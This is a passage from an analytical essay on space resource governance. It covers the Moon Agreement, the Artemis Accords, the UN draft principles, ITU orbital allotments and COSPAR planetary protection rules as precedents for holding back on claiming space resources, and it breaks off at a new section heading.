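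Those who see no moratorium in the Moon Agreement argue that the drafters would have written one explicitly. Diplomats knew how to do so, since the General Assembly had called for an explicit moratorium on deep seabed mining in 1969. The words "in place" also suggest that the ban on ownership stops applying once someone removes the material. Article 11 requires activities involving natural resources to be compatible with the future regime's purposes, which suggests that some could begin before the regime exists, although the drafters may have had only prospecting and sampling in mind.

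A moratorium is also open to a practical objection, because people often find out whether a mine is feasible by trying to run one. A complete ban on trying could therefore prevent the feasibility condition that serves as the trigger from ever being met.

The Agreement's wording better fits the reading without a moratorium. Even under that reading, a country that began large-scale mining while refusing to negotiate would be breaking its promise. The Agreement probably obliges its parties to negotiate before anyone mines on a large scale, but not to wait until the negotiations succeed.

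Commentators disagree about what the Agreement implies about the 1967 treaty. The space lawyers Steven Freeland and Ram Jakhu argue that exploitation can't in itself be appropriation, because the Agreement repeats the ban on appropriation yet aims to promote exploitation. Sandler reads the Agreement as an attempt to clarify that the ban does cover extraction. The words "in place" support Freeland and Jakhu's reading. But parties that put off writing the rules for mining hadn't agreed on much, so the Agreement is a poor guide to what the 1967 treaty means.

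The dispute has had little practical effect because the space powers did not join the Agreement. The Soviet Union had resisted the common heritage clause during the negotiations and never signed. In the United States, the L5 Society, a group of space settlement enthusiasts, hired a lobbyist to fight the Agreement, and the Senate never voted on it. Opponents feared that countries without space programmes would use their majority to write the regime's rules and collect much of the proceeds.

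The Moon Agreement's history casts some doubt on MacAskill's hope that governments will readily give up something they don't expect to have. In 1979 nobody was close to mining the Moon, yet the superpowers still refused to join. They may have objected less to waiting than to promising a regime whose terms they couldn't foresee. They might have been more willing to accept a trigger that set a simple limit without committing them to equitable sharing.

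Only 18 countries ratified the Agreement. One of them, Saudi Arabia, signed the Artemis Accords in July 2022, gave notice of withdrawal from the Agreement six months later, and had left by January 2024. That left 17 parties, so six governments could request a conference and nine could convene it. Any rules they adopted would bind only the parties, which do not include the United States, China or Russia.

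### National permission and the Artemis Accords

While the Agreement made little progress, the United States began to establish its own interpretation with the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015. The Act gives American citizens the right to "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" space resources that they obtain lawfully. Congress added that it was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body.

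Three countries followed with laws of their own:

- Luxembourg (2017) recognised private ownership of extracted material and offered subsidies to mining companies that set up there.
- The United Arab Emirates (2019) provided for commercial mining but postponed its licensing system.
- Japan (2021) lets companies apply for government permission to extract and use space resources.

None of these countries claims territory, but competition between them could weaken the supervision that Article VI requires. If one government demands an expensive safety review and another doesn't, a company can register with the second, as shipowners do when they register ships in countries with less demanding rules.

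In April 2020 President Trump ordered the State Department to encourage foreign support for the American position, and later that year NASA offered to buy lunar soil. Companies would collect 50 to 500 grams, photograph it, and transfer ownership to NASA on the spot. Four companies won contracts, one of them for $1. NASA Administrator Jim Bridenstine said the agency aimed to establish a norm that companies may extract resources.

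The Artemis Accords did more to spread the norm. The United States negotiated them with one country at a time. Osada (2022) explains in *Governance of Space Resources Activities* that Washington avoided COPUOS partly because it was slow, at a time when NASA hoped to put people on the Moon by 2024. Eight countries signed in October 2020. The total stood at 76 in September 2026, after Albania, Croatia, Côte d'Ivoire and San Marino joined (Dooren, 2026, *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories*). Uzbekistan became the 77th on 19 October (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*).

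Signatories of the Artemis Accords affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". The word "inherently" was probably a compromise. It implies that some extraction might be appropriation, perhaps because of its scale or because of how a company keeps others away, but the Accords do not define which extraction would count.

They also provide for safety zones, areas around a base or mine where operators expect visitors to coordinate with them first. This is sensible because lunar dust is sharp and abrasive, and a rocket landing too close could blast it into someone else's equipment. Supporters add that signatories remain committed to free access. But Freeman reports in *The impact of US-China strategic competition on the idea of space* that sceptics fear a grab for lunar resources, with the zones serving as territory.

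The zones are supposed to last only as long as the operation does, which is less reassuring for a mine than for a two-week experiment. When Japan passed its law, the lunar company ispace welcomed the chance to "operate continuously in a fixed location on the Moon". The most useful locations are scarce, since a mine near the south pole would ideally have ice in a permanently dark crater and a nearby ridge with almost constant sunlight. A company could lawfully occupy one of these sites for decades without making any claim to it.

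#### Whether all this has changed the law

The Accords are a political commitment, not a treaty. States can also make law through custom, but Sandler explains that this takes both consistent practice by states in general and their acceptance that the law requires it. National statutes and a few purchases of lunar soil do not meet these requirements. Many states reject the American reading, and Sandler doubts that major powers would accept a customary rule that conflicted with their interests.

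The space lawyer Philip De Man goes further, arguing that a few countries' practice shouldn't be enough to reinterpret a treaty meant to protect the equality of all. This objection was stronger when four countries had passed mining laws and eight had signed the Accords. The Accords now have 77 signatories, so it is hard to call the American reading the view of a few countries. But most signatories can't mine anything in space, and they may have signed mainly to take part in NASA's missions.

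Several signatories of the Accords also belong to the Moon Agreement. Osada singles out Australia and Mexico, which may have to explain how they can treat the Moon as common heritage while supporting national permission to mine it. The Netherlands, Belgium, Austria and Chile have since put themselves in the same position. These states could argue that the Accords govern how to mine safely until the Agreement's regime exists, but that argument holds only if the Agreement contains no moratorium.

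China and Russia have stayed out of the Accords and are planning a rival base, the International Lunar Research Station. Rogozin compared the Accords to the invasion of Iraq, and a Chinese military expert quoted in state media likened them to European colonial enclosure. Neither country has joined the Moon Agreement.

Freeman describes how the United States and China switched positions on calling space a global commons. The United States used to use the term but rejected it in 2020. China had distrusted it as a tool of American hegemony, but in 2024 its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, used it. China has its own plans for lunar mining, and the term commits it to little. The term appears in none of the treaties, and it can mean either that the resources belong to everyone or only that everyone may take them.

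### The United Nations draft

Since 2021 a COPUOS working group has been trying to write principles that both camps can accept. Its work plan, on the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs page *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, calls for final principles and a final report in 2027. COPUOS would have to agree to the principles by consensus, and the General Assembly might then adopt them as a resolution.

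Delegates began detailed discussion in May 2025, working from the United Nations' *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025). Freeland, who prepared it, split the draft in two. The first part contains ideas on which delegations seemed broadly to agree, such as safety, peaceful purposes and free access. The second contains clauses without that support, and most of what matters for interim restraint is there:

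- Extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", nearly the same words as in the Accords.
- Countries may establish temporary safety zones.
- Countries must avoid depleting the resources of an area, or destroying a celestial body that contains them.
- A later revision could add benefit sharing, an international licensing system, or reserves on the Moon and elsewhere.

According to Open Lunar's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025), delegations widely endorsed fairness between generations in principle, but putting it into practice remained contentious. Freeland and Ahmed's *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* records the proposals made at the session. One member wanted countries to consider an international body to ensure compliance. A passage still in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, would state that the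 principles create no legally binding obligations.

Space Renaissance International reported that at a meeting in September 2025 the working group provisionally added language like the extraction clause to the main principle on appropriation. If that language stays, a UN text will contain the view that the United States has promoted since 1979.

The April 2026 session mostly changed the procedure. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, Freeland reported an agreement to go through the preamble, the definitions and then each principle in order. He promised a consolidated draft by early September and up to six more meetings before the 2027 session, the first on 24 September. He announced no settlement of the disputed clauses.

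The 2025 draft that delegates started from contains no moratorium, though it would require countries to supervise their companies, share information and consult anyone whose activities they might disrupt. Bracketed words in its definition of space resources exclude satellite orbits and solar energy. If that wording stays, someone building a Dyson swarm would have to follow the principles when mining metal for the collectors but not when capturing sunlight.

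### Does consuming a whole asteroid appropriate it?

Bennu is an asteroid about 500 metres wide with a mass of roughly 73 million tonnes. A NASA spacecraft has already taken a small sample from it. Suppose a company sends machines to mine it until nothing is left.

On the American reading, the company might be able to remove all 73 million tonnes of Bennu without breaking the ban on appropriation, because it would own each tonne it removed without ever claiming the asteroid itself. The American act of 2015 seems to allow this, since it defines an asteroid resource as one found "on or within a single asteroid" and sets no limit on how much a company may remove.

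The fishing comparison fails when a company consumes a whole asteroid. A fleet that catches every fish in the sea has done something terrible, but other ships can still cross the sea. An asteroid is both the resource and the place, so consuming it removes both. Article I provides for free access to all areas of celestial bodies, and nobody can have access to an area that a company has turned into fuel and girders. Consuming an asteroid therefore looks like appropriation "by means of use", whatever one thinks about taking a few tonnes of ice.

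A defender of the American view can reply that the treaty protects access to celestial bodies while they exist and doesn't promise that they will always exist. Bennu is also one of an enormous number of asteroids, so losing it would hardly exclude anyone from space. This is fair for Bennu, but the same reasoning applies equally to every asteroid after it, with no point at which the company should stop.

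Some lawyers have suggested that a rock small enough to move shouldn't count as a celestial body. That would treat Bennu as a movable object rather than as territory, but the size limit would rise as technology improved. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide, by crashing a spacecraft into it. An actor with far more energy could move far larger bodies, so the treaty would protect fewer and fewer bodies from those most able to take them.

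The UN draft addresses the problem more directly. Even its less disputed part would require countries to restore mined areas to their original condition as far as practicable, which is impossible if the whole body has been mined away. The disputed clause against destroying a celestial body would come close to banning such mining. Space Renaissance International is enthusiastic about private mining but supports that clause for the sake of later arrivals, so investors' interests and a limit on mining whole asteroids may be easier to reconcile than they look. However, it wants countries to consult about depletion and opposes giving an international authority the power to approve mining.

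The clause needs revision because, read literally, it also means countries should avoid exhausting a single small deposit of ice, and most mines eventually exhaust their deposits. A numerical limit would be clearer. Suppose companies needed international approval to take more than a tenth of any asteroid. If a self-expanding mine doubled its total haul every year, it would reach that limit a little over three years before it finished the asteroid (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3), so inspectors would have only that long to act.

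Governments might be able to adopt such a limit without a new treaty. Sandler proposes that the parties to the Outer Space Treaty hold regular conferences, like those under the UN climate convention, where they could agree on what the treaty's undefined terms mean without sending an amendment to national legislatures. Sandler mainly wants to give companies clearer rules, but the same procedure could establish that taking more than a stated share of a celestial body counts as appropriation. However, the United States, China and Russia would all have to agree, and any of them could later leave the treaty on one year's notice.

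## Geostationary orbit positions reserved for countries that cannot yet use them

In 1988 governments found a way to share geostationary orbit without making anyone wait. Countries with satellites kept launching them, while other countries received orbital positions they could use whenever they were ready. The arrangement is still in force, so there is a long record of what happens to positions reserved this way.

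The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, administers the reserved positions under the Radio Regulations, a binding treaty that governments revise every three or four years at a world radio conference.

### Why room over the equator is scarce

A satellite about 35,800 km above the equator orbits at the same rate as the Earth turns. It appears to stand still from the ground, so a dish can point at it without moving. This works only at that altitude and only over the equator, so all such satellites must share one circular orbit.

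The circle is about 265,000 km long, which is plenty of room for the satellites themselves. The real limit is radio interference. A dish picks up signals from a cone of sky whose width in degrees is roughly

70 × wavelength ÷ dish diameter

A 1.2-metre dish receiving television at 12 GHz, where the wavelength is 2.5 cm, has a beam about 1.5 degrees wide. If two satellites are closer together than this and send to the same area on the same frequencies, the dish can't separate them. A spacing of two degrees would give 180 positions around the orbit, and fewer than half of them would be visible from any one place.

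Satellites can share a position if they use different frequencies or cover different areas, and operators of neighbouring satellites can agree on ways to place them closer together. According to ITU's *WRC-23 decisions included in the Minutes of Plenary meetings* (2024), China reached agreements for a satellite at 163° east, one degree from Japanese networks on one side and Australian ones on the other. But an operator already in place has less reason to compromise than a newcomer.

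For most frequencies, the rule is first come, first served. According to the ITU's overview of the space regulations, a government files its plans, negotiates with governments whose earlier filings might suffer interference, and then enters the satellite in the Master Register. Later filers must take that entry into account. The system wastes little as long as countries file only for satellites they mean to launch.

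Officially, filing first gives nobody priority, and registration doesn't create a permanent right. In practice, a newcomer has to negotiate with everyone who filed earlier, while an established operator can replace each old satellite with a new one. A country that couldn't afford a satellite in the 1970s had good reason to think the best positions would be full by the time it could.

### The Bogotá Declaration and what came of it

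In December 1976 seven countries on the equator tried to solve this by claiming the orbit. Colombia, Congo, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire issued the *Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries*, better known as the Bogotá Declaration. Brazil attended as an observer. According to *The Bogotá Declaration and the Curious Case of Geostationary Orbit*, in the Denver Journal of International Law & Policy, the seven countries felt the Outer Space Treaty's ban on appropriation had unfairly taken a natural resource from them.

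To get round the ban, they argued that the orbit exists only because of the Earth's gravity and so "must not be considered part of outer space", as quoted in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*. The stretches above their land would then be national territory, and anyone placing a satellite there would need permission. They made no claim to the stretches above the open sea, which they regarded as the common heritage of mankind.

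The argument that the geostationary orbit isn't in outer space because it depends on the Earth's gravity is poor physics, since the same would be true of the Moon's orbit. The gravity of the whole Earth also holds the satellite in place, not just that of the country underneath. The equatorial countries' complaint was more reasonable, because an operator that keeps replacing its satellite at one position for fifty years has arguably appropriated that position "by means of use". But their remedy was a new appropriation. It would have transferred the benefit from countries with rockets to countries on the equator, and done nothing for countries in neither group, such as Bolivia and Bangladesh.

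Other governments rejected the claim. Oberst (2002) recalls in *Equitable Access To Space* that radio conferences had to debate it in the 1980s but that nobody took it seriously. Colombia raised it again at the 2015 conference, where a group of delegations replied that the conference couldn't recognise it, according to the ITU's record.

The equatorial countries had more success with the ITU's basic law. Its 1973 convention called the orbit a limited natural resource and required equitable access based on each country's needs and technical facilities, which favored countries that had rockets. In 1982 governments replaced that test with "the special needs of the developing countries and the geographical situation of particular countries", wording that is now in Article 44 of the ITU's constitution. The delegations that answered Colombia in 2015 added that "geographical situation" gives no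 country preferential rights.

A conference in two sessions, in 1985 and 1988, turned the principle into a plan. Developing countries wanted guaranteed positions, but countries with many satellites feared that a fixed plan would leave capacity idle and tie everyone to old technology. The compromise reserved places in bands that few satellites yet used and kept the busiest bands first come, first served.

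Established operators therefore gave up little, which supports MacAskill's hope that governments will concede what they don't expect to need soon. Unlike the Moon Agreement, the 1988 plan also specified what each government would get and what it would have to leave alone.

### What a country receives and how it uses it

One of the two sets of plans, in Appendices 30 and 30A of the Radio Regulations, covers satellite broadcasting. Appendix 30 covers the signals coming down from the satellite, and Appendix 30A covers the links that send programmes up to it. In general each country in Europe, Africa and the Middle East has 10 channels at one position, and each country in Asia and the Pacific has 12. The Americas have a separate plan, which is easier to modify.

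Appendix 30B, produced by the 1988 session, covers links to fixed ground stations, such as those that carry telephone calls and data. Under the 2015 revision, ITU's *Appendix 30B (Rev.WRC-15)*, each allotment consists of an orbital position, 800 MHz of bandwidth in each direction, and a beam that covers the national territory. Andorra's allotment has as much bandwidth as Argentina's, and allotments have no expiry date.

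To turn an allotment into an assignment, the ITU's term for a place that a particular satellite may use, a government goes through these steps:

1. It sends the satellite's technical details to the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau, between two and eight years before it plans to start.
2. The Bureau calculates how much interference the satellite would cause. If the design stays within the limits of the allotment, the government doesn't need other countries' consent.
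3. The Bureau moves the entry from the plan to a list of assignments, where it has protection against anything filed later.
4. The government puts a satellite in position, keeps it there for 90 days and reports that the assignment is in use. The 2015 text gives it eight years from the first filing.
5. If it misses the deadline, the Bureau cancels the assignment and puts the allotment back in the plan.

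The last step makes this a real reservation, because a country that fails to use its allotment can try again. Under first come, first served, a country that files but fails to launch loses its place in the queue.

Other satellites can use the same bands while an allotment is unused. A government may file for an "additional system" and keep its own allotment, but it needs the consent of any country whose allotment the system would harm and any country whose territory it would serve. On paper, an unused allotment has better protection than a working satellite, because the Bureau can provisionally list an additional system over the objection of someone with a competing assignment, but cannot list one that would harm a country's allotment unless that country consents.

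### Consent by silence

That protection had a large gap. If a government didn't answer a request for consent within four months, the rules at first counted its silence as a refusal. But the applicant could then ask the Bureau to send a reminder, and if another 30 days passed without a decision, the silence counted as agreement.

Many governments never answered, in most cases because they lacked the staff and expertise, according to ITU's *Report by the Radio Regulations Board to WRC-23* (2023). In some cases the Bureau couldn't reach them because its email address or fax number for them was out of date. According to an ITU seminar paper, the designers of the 1988 plan meant each country's signal to be at least 21 decibels stronger than all interference combined, a ratio of about 126 to 1. Each time a government's silence was treated as agreement, that margin could shrink, until the country's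 allotment was still in the plan but difficult to use.

The countries that most needed the reservation were the least able to defend it. An expiry clause can end a pause on space claims when talks stall, and the ITU's default rule, under which silence could count as agreement, weakened the reservation in a similar way but more slowly. If silence had counted as refusal throughout, applicants would have had to wait or redesign their satellites, but the reserved places would have kept their value. The Board began copying reminders to regional organisations but refused to let them answer for their members, because the rules didn't allow it.

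Few countries have been taking up their allotments. Between January 2019 and May 2023, according to the ITU, governments made six requests to convert an allotment in the Appendix 30B plan, from Romania, Nepal, Pakistan, South Korea, Italy and Mongolia. Over the same period they made 112 requests for additional systems covering more than their own territory, 35 of them from France, home of the operator Eutelsat. These figures count requests rather than satellites and exclude allotments converted before 2019, but the bands set aside for everyone were attracting far more interest from international operators than from the countries with reserved places.

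Some of those operators work through other countries' governments. Papua New Guinea, for instance, has an entry for a network called New Dawn at 62° east. That position is below the horizon from Port Moresby, so most of the network's customers must be elsewhere.

The reservation was meant to keep places open for later, and other satellites could use the spectrum in the meantime, so low use alone doesn't show that it failed. Deterioration of the reserved assignments is better evidence of failure, and it was widespread. In 2019 governments gave countries whose broadcasting assignments had deteriorated a one-time chance to give up the old position and file for a better one. The Bureau found 55 countries that qualified. Forty-five applied, many with the Bureau's help in finding a position, and 41 completed the technical filings. The other four (Afghanistan, Equatorial Guinea, Malta and Seychelles)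 lacked the resources to negotiate. The 2023 radio conference confirmed the 41 new entries.

Repairs to the Appendix 30B plan have gone less far. A second measure from 2019, meant to improve access to those bands, had attracted no filings by mid-2023. The 2023 conference then adopted ITU's *Resolution 126 (WRC-23)* (2023), which applies where a government gained an affected country's consent through that country's silence. The two can now sign an agreement, after which the Bureau updates the allotment's interference figures. This could restore a good deal of what was lost, but only if the government that gained the consent is willing to sign.

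Countries that didn't exist in 1988 can have trouble getting an allotment in the ITU's Appendix 30B plan. In July 2023 seven ITU members, among them Estonia, Eritrea and Timor-Leste, still had none. Seven others, including Croatia and South Sudan, had asked for one in 2020 and found numerous satellite networks in the way. The rules put such requests ahead of applications that the Bureau hasn't started to examine, but they don't remove existing systems. A plan that gave every existing government a share of the solar system would have the same problem unless it reserved something for new countries.

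### Tonga and the paper satellites

Outside the planned bands, a poor country could also get positions by filing early. Between 1988 and 1990 Tonga, which had about 100,000 people and no satellites, filed for 16 positions over the Pacific, and a company linked to its royal family set out to rent them to foreign operators. Intelsat complained that Tonga was speculating with a shared resource. Tonga settled for six positions and leased some of them. In 1993 an Indonesian company put a satellite in one that Tonga claimed, and the two countries had to resolve the dispute between themselves.

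Tonga arguably did nothing worse than the countries that had filed before it. It earned money from a resource it couldn't otherwise use, which is one form of equitable access. But if every small country had done the same, the queue would have filled with positions for rent, and operators with real satellites would have paid whoever filed first.

Governments filed for "paper satellites" that might never be built, because a filing cost little and a place in the queue could be valuable. By 2002, Oberst writes, the ITU's procedures had obviously failed to keep up with the number of filings. A review that governments ordered in 1994 led to a rule that filers must show evidence of a real project, such as the names of the satellite's manufacturer and launch company. They also had to start using the position within a fixed period, now seven years.

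Operators found ways to meet the deadline without providing a lasting service. A satellite has to stay at a position for 90 days, after which its owner can suspend the registration for up to three years. Ignoring travel time, one satellite could therefore keep about 13 positions alive:

(3 × 365 + 90) ÷ 90 ≈ 13

Operators can also lease a satellite that is already in orbit. ITU records show one that was used to activate registrations at 13 positions between 2015 and 2023. The Radio Regulations Board doesn't consider this misuse if unrelated operators each had a genuine need. It objects to repeatedly activating the same registration for short periods, and it reported one case in which a satellite stayed at one position while it was used to maintain registrations at two others nearby.

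### Low orbit, where nobody has a reserved share

The ITU has no comparable plan for low orbits. A satellite there passes over many countries in an hour and a half, so the ITU cannot reserve a fixed position for each country. Governments could in principle reserve frequencies or a share of total capacity instead.

In 2019, ITU member states adopted deployment milestones for satellites in certain frequency bands. A company planning 10,000 satellites needs only one in orbit seven years after filing. It then has two more years to deploy 10% of the fleet, five to deploy 50% and seven to deploy all of it. If it has only 300 satellites in orbit at the 10% deadline, it can keep the right to ten times that number, or 3,000.

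Deadlines do remove claims that exist only on paper. In one group of high-frequency bands, 27 systems in non-geostationary orbits had to start operating by November 2022. By mid-2023, governments had reported three of them in use and asked for more time for a fourth, and the Bureau was going to cancel the other 23. But milestones do nothing for a country that isn't ready, and they encourage a company that is ready to occupy as much as it can, as fast as it can, which is close to a "seizers keepers" rule with deadlines.

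The Board has seen filings for fleets of tens to hundreds of thousands of satellites, and it warns that some could in effect take over whole frequency bands. It also suggested making filers explain why they need so many satellites, though the Bureau wouldn't examine the explanations. Very large fleets might also be a step towards capturing the Sun's energy, so the practice of letting the first builder keep what it fills could matter well beyond communications.

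The 2027 radio conference will consider equitable access to another set of bands, between 37.5 and 51.4 GHz. The African Telecommunications Union proposed this agenda item. According to the Uganda Communications Commission's *Brief of AI 1.6* (2026) ("AI" means "agenda item"), African governments worry that first-come, first-served access may shut developing countries out. The item covers both geostationary satellites and low-orbit fleets. The ITU's agenda lists about 5,000 MHz in each direction, more than six times what an Appendix 30B allotment provides.

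These bands are still lightly used, as the 1988 bands were, so a reservation would take little from existing services. But by mid-2023 governments had filed 68 requests for non-geostationary systems in them, and each one that becomes a working fleet will make it harder to agree on a reserved share. The ITU (2026) posted draft conference text on the item in November. A separate ITU group is working on fair use of low orbits more generally.

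### Why users respect the register

The ITU has no police and can't stop a launch. Its rules work as well as they do because operators want the assurance, which comes with registration, that other governments will keep their satellites from interfering with the signal. A communications satellite that suffers constant interference is nearly worthless, however powerful the country that launched it. Its owner also needs permission to operate ground stations in each country it serves. Respecting other countries' reserved places is part of what operators must do in return.

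Users who don't need protection from interference can avoid much of that burden. A provision called No. 4.4 lets a government use frequencies outside the normal rules if it causes no harmful interference and accepts any it receives. By June 2023, 488 satellite networks and systems were registered on these terms. Relatively few were for uses such as experimental satellites. The Board noted that commercial operators increasingly relied on the provision, often to be the first to use a band. Military systems have a separate exemption, and the Board worried that some governments were invoking it to block inquiries into whether a registered satellite existed. The Board can do little when a government refuses to comply. One country's broadcasting stations have interfered with its neighbours' since at least 2005, and in 2023 the Board was still urging it to stop.

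Even so, the allotment plans are good evidence that reserving a share for absent parties can work when the body that keeps the register also controls something users need. The same approach might work for lunar mining. A company whose investors want secure title could receive internationally recognised rights to one site if it left another for later arrivals, much as the deep seabed regime reserves mining areas. Control over radio frequencies could add some leverage, since lunar bases will need clear frequencies too. *ITU Calls for Spectrum Work to Support Lunar Missions* (Jewett, 2026) reports that ITU members adopted a resolution in November 2026 strengthening the ITU's role in radio communications around the Moon.

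A reservation is also easier to repair when use leaves the resource intact. An orbital position can be reused once its old satellite has gone, which is why 41 countries could replace degraded assignments with better ones. A reserved share of ice could not be restored this way after a company had burned the ice as fuel. A register would have the least influence over self-replicating probes bound for other stars, because their owner would need neither customers on Earth nor protection from interference by neighbours' signals.

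## Planetary protection rules that space agencies follow voluntarily

For about sixty years, space agencies have largely followed the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR) rules against carrying life between planets. The ITU gets cooperation because satellite operators need its register, but COSPAR has nothing comparable to withhold. Its rules protect the chance to find out whether life ever arose on Mars or elsewhere, which makes them a precedent for holding back now to learn something later.

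COSPAR is a scientific body and can't make law. An international council of scientific unions set it up in 1958 to coordinate space research, and it had 43 national members in 2017, according to the American National Academies. The binding rule is Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, which requires countries to explore other worlds "so as to avoid their harmful contamination" and to protect the Earth from whatever their spacecraft bring back. The treaty doesn't define harmful contamination or set any limits.

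COSPAR's policy sets the limits, and COSPAR (2026) describes it as a voluntary standard, not legally binding, that guides countries in complying with the treaty. A country that ignored these limits would not automatically break Article IX, but it would need another way to show that it had avoided contamination. Most agencies find it easier to adopt the policy and make it binding on their own projects. The European Space Agency (ESA), for example, has a policy that complies with COSPAR's because all its member states have joined the treaty (ESA, *Planetary Protection*).

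A panel drafts the policy, and COSPAR's governing bureau approves it. *Briefing and updates from the COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection* (Coustenis, Hedman and Doran, 2024) lists 12 panel members appointed by space agencies and 11 independent experts. The panel that endorsed the current version included members from the United States, China and Russia, whose governments disagree about whether anyone may own lunar ice.

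### The five categories

How much care a mission must take depends on where it is going and what it will do there:

- **Category I** covers missions to bodies of no direct interest for the origin of life, such as Jupiter's moon Io. They need almost no precautions.
- **Category II** covers bodies that are of interest but where contamination is unlikely to spoil later research, such as Venus, comets and the Moon. The mission team mainly has to supply documents.
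- **Category III** covers spacecraft that fly past or orbit Mars and most icy worlds. Engineers assemble them in clean rooms and plan their routes to avoid accidental crashes.
- **Category IV** covers landers on those same bodies, which must also meet limits on the microbes they carry.
- **Category V** covers any mission that brings samples back, in addition to its category on the way out. Material from Mars must stay sealed until scientists have sterilised it or tested it for life.

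The precautions have time limits. The "period of biological exploration" lasts 50 years from each spacecraft's launch for Mars, and 1,000 years from the start of this century for icy worlds. Strict treatment was once reserved for Europa and Enceladus, two moons with oceans under their ice. The 2026 version extended it to icy worlds in general, unless a mission team can justify an exception. It also made temperature the test of where contamination matters, because no known organism from Earth can reproduce below −28°C.

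### Counting spores on a Mars lander

A Mars lander that isn't looking for living organisms may carry at most 500,000 bacterial spores. At most 300,000 of them may be on its surfaces, averaging no more than 300 per square metre. Spores are dormant bacteria with tough coats, so they are the most likely to survive the trip.

To count bacterial spores on a spacecraft, technicians take samples with swabs and wipes. They heat each sample to 80°C for 15 minutes, which kills most bacteria that aren't spores. They then keep what is left on a nutrient jelly at 32°C for 72 hours and count the colonies. The count leaves out any microbe that won't grow on that jelly, so it indicates how clean the spacecraft is but doesn't give the total number of microbes on it.

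Mars Pathfinder, which landed in 1997, was far below the limits. The National Academies' *Approaches to Bioburden Reduction for Lander Missions to Mars* reports final figures of 14.9 spores per square metre and about 29,000 spores in total.

The limit is 10,000 times stricter for a lander that searches for life or enters a "special region", where microbes from Earth might grow. Its surfaces may carry only 30 spores, although the team can often apply this limit just to the parts that touch the samples or the region.

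Both limits go back to the two Viking landers, which NASA launched in 1975 to look for life on Mars. Workers assembled them in clean rooms and got the surfaces below 300 spores per square metre and 300,000 overall, roughly the standard for an ordinary lander today. They then sealed each lander inside a shield and heated it until every part had spent at least 30 hours at 111.7°C or more. Nobody could open the shield to count the survivors. NASA instead used laboratory data on how a hardy species dies in heat, and credited the baking with a 10,000-fold reduction:

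300,000 ÷ 10,000 = 30 spores

Building a lander that could survive the baking was harder than the baking itself. Each lander had about 61,000 parts, according to *When Biospheres Collide*, Meltzer's (2011) history of NASA's planetary protection programme. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory oversaw tests on more than 40,000 parts of 262 types. Some solders could turn brittle and crack. Silver-zinc batteries leaked after heating, so NASA chose heavier nickel-cadmium ones. Engineers also designed a new tape recorder made almost entirely of metal, including the tape.

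The Viking project cost $1.06 billion, including $610 million to develop the landers, according to The Planetary Society's *The Cost of NASA's Viking missions*. The cost of sterilisation is hard to separate out because sterilisation affected the choice of so many parts. People often quote a rough estimate of a tenth of the total, or about $100 million. NASA had also planned a third lander, partly in case one of the others had to be repaired and baked again, but cancelled it in 1974 to save $9 million, according to a NASA history reproduced on Solar Views.

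### Dividing up a permitted risk

NASA's first rule, in 1959, required anything that might hit another world to be completely sterile. Complete sterilization would have wrecked the equipment, so scientists started asking how much risk they could accept. In 1962, L. D. Jaffe of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory estimated that the best methods could reduce the chance of a surviving microbe to about 1 in 10,000 per landing. A NASA conference adopted that figure as its goal, and COSPAR adopted a similar goal in 1964.

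From 1966, COSPAR recommended that all missions together have no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of contaminating a given planet during the period of exploration, which was originally 20 years. It divided this risk among the spacefaring nations, and the American share was 4.4 in 10,000. NASA divided that share among its missions. It allowed each Viking spacecraft 1 in 10,000, so the pair used about 45% of the American share.

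To check a design against its allowance, engineers multiplied a chain of estimates. In simplified form:

risk ≈ spores that reach the ground alive × chance that any one of them multiplies

A panel of American scientists put a spore's chance of multiplying on Mars at about 3 in a billion, but was so unsure that NASA used one in a million for Viking. If all 30 spores left after baking had reached the ground alive, the risk would have been 3 in 100,000, within the allowance. With 300,000 spores, it would have been about one in four. NASA's actual calculation also accounted for spores that never left the lander or died in ultraviolet light, but the result was similar. According to the National Academies, the one-in-a-million figure meant that NASA had to bake the landers but not the orbiters.

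This method is weak because its answer depends heavily on the chance that a spore reaching the ground will grow, which nobody knows. If the allowed risk of contamination is 1 in 10,000, then 100 live spores may reach the ground if each has a one in a million chance of growing, but more than 30,000 may if the chance is 3 in a billion. In 1982 American advisers proposed replacing the calculations with a simpler policy, which led to today's categories.

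Still, the division of risk is the part of this history closest to interim restraint, because it set a limit for all countries combined and gave each one a share. A limit on each mission doesn't cap the total, because if companies could each take one small asteroid, enough companies could take them all.

### Why agencies went along

COSPAR has no inspectors and relies on agencies to report what they have done. The Soviet Union said it sterilised its Mars probes, but outsiders couldn't check. As far as anyone can tell, compliance has been high, and several conditions made it easy.

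Very few organisations were involved. Only the United States, the Soviet Union and China have landed working spacecraft on Mars, and every attempt has had government backing. Agencies that expect to work together for decades have reason to keep each other's trust, and a space agency can't ignore its government's treaty obligations as easily as a small company can.

Scientists also wrote the rules largely for their own benefit, since an agency that broke them on a mission to look for life would be spoiling its own experiment. Viking's instruments were so sensitive that bacteria carried from Earth could have produced a false discovery of life, and the National Academies recall that going to Mars only to detect such bacteria seemed pointless. ESA's *Rosalind Franklin* rover, which will look for life on Mars, has an "ultraclean zone" with a limit of 0.03 spores per square metre, ten thousand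 times stricter than the general limit of 300.

Agencies could also afford to follow the rules. Sinibaldi (2026), in *Testing the hypothesis*, reviewed ESA's missions and estimated that planetary protection took up to about 5% of the cost of a Mars lander. More than half of that was for laboratories, clean rooms and new methods, which later missions can partly reuse. Planetary protection may have accounted for 10–15% of the cost of the British lander Beagle 2 because the project needed Europe's first clean facility of this kind. For JUICE, which is on its way to Jupiter's moons, the share was well below 1%.

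Governments can refuse a launch. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes them responsible for private missions, and in the United States the Federal Aviation Administration reviews the payload before it licenses a commercial launch. Governments would need the same power to enforce a ban on self-replicating probes.

### Undeclared animals on a private lander

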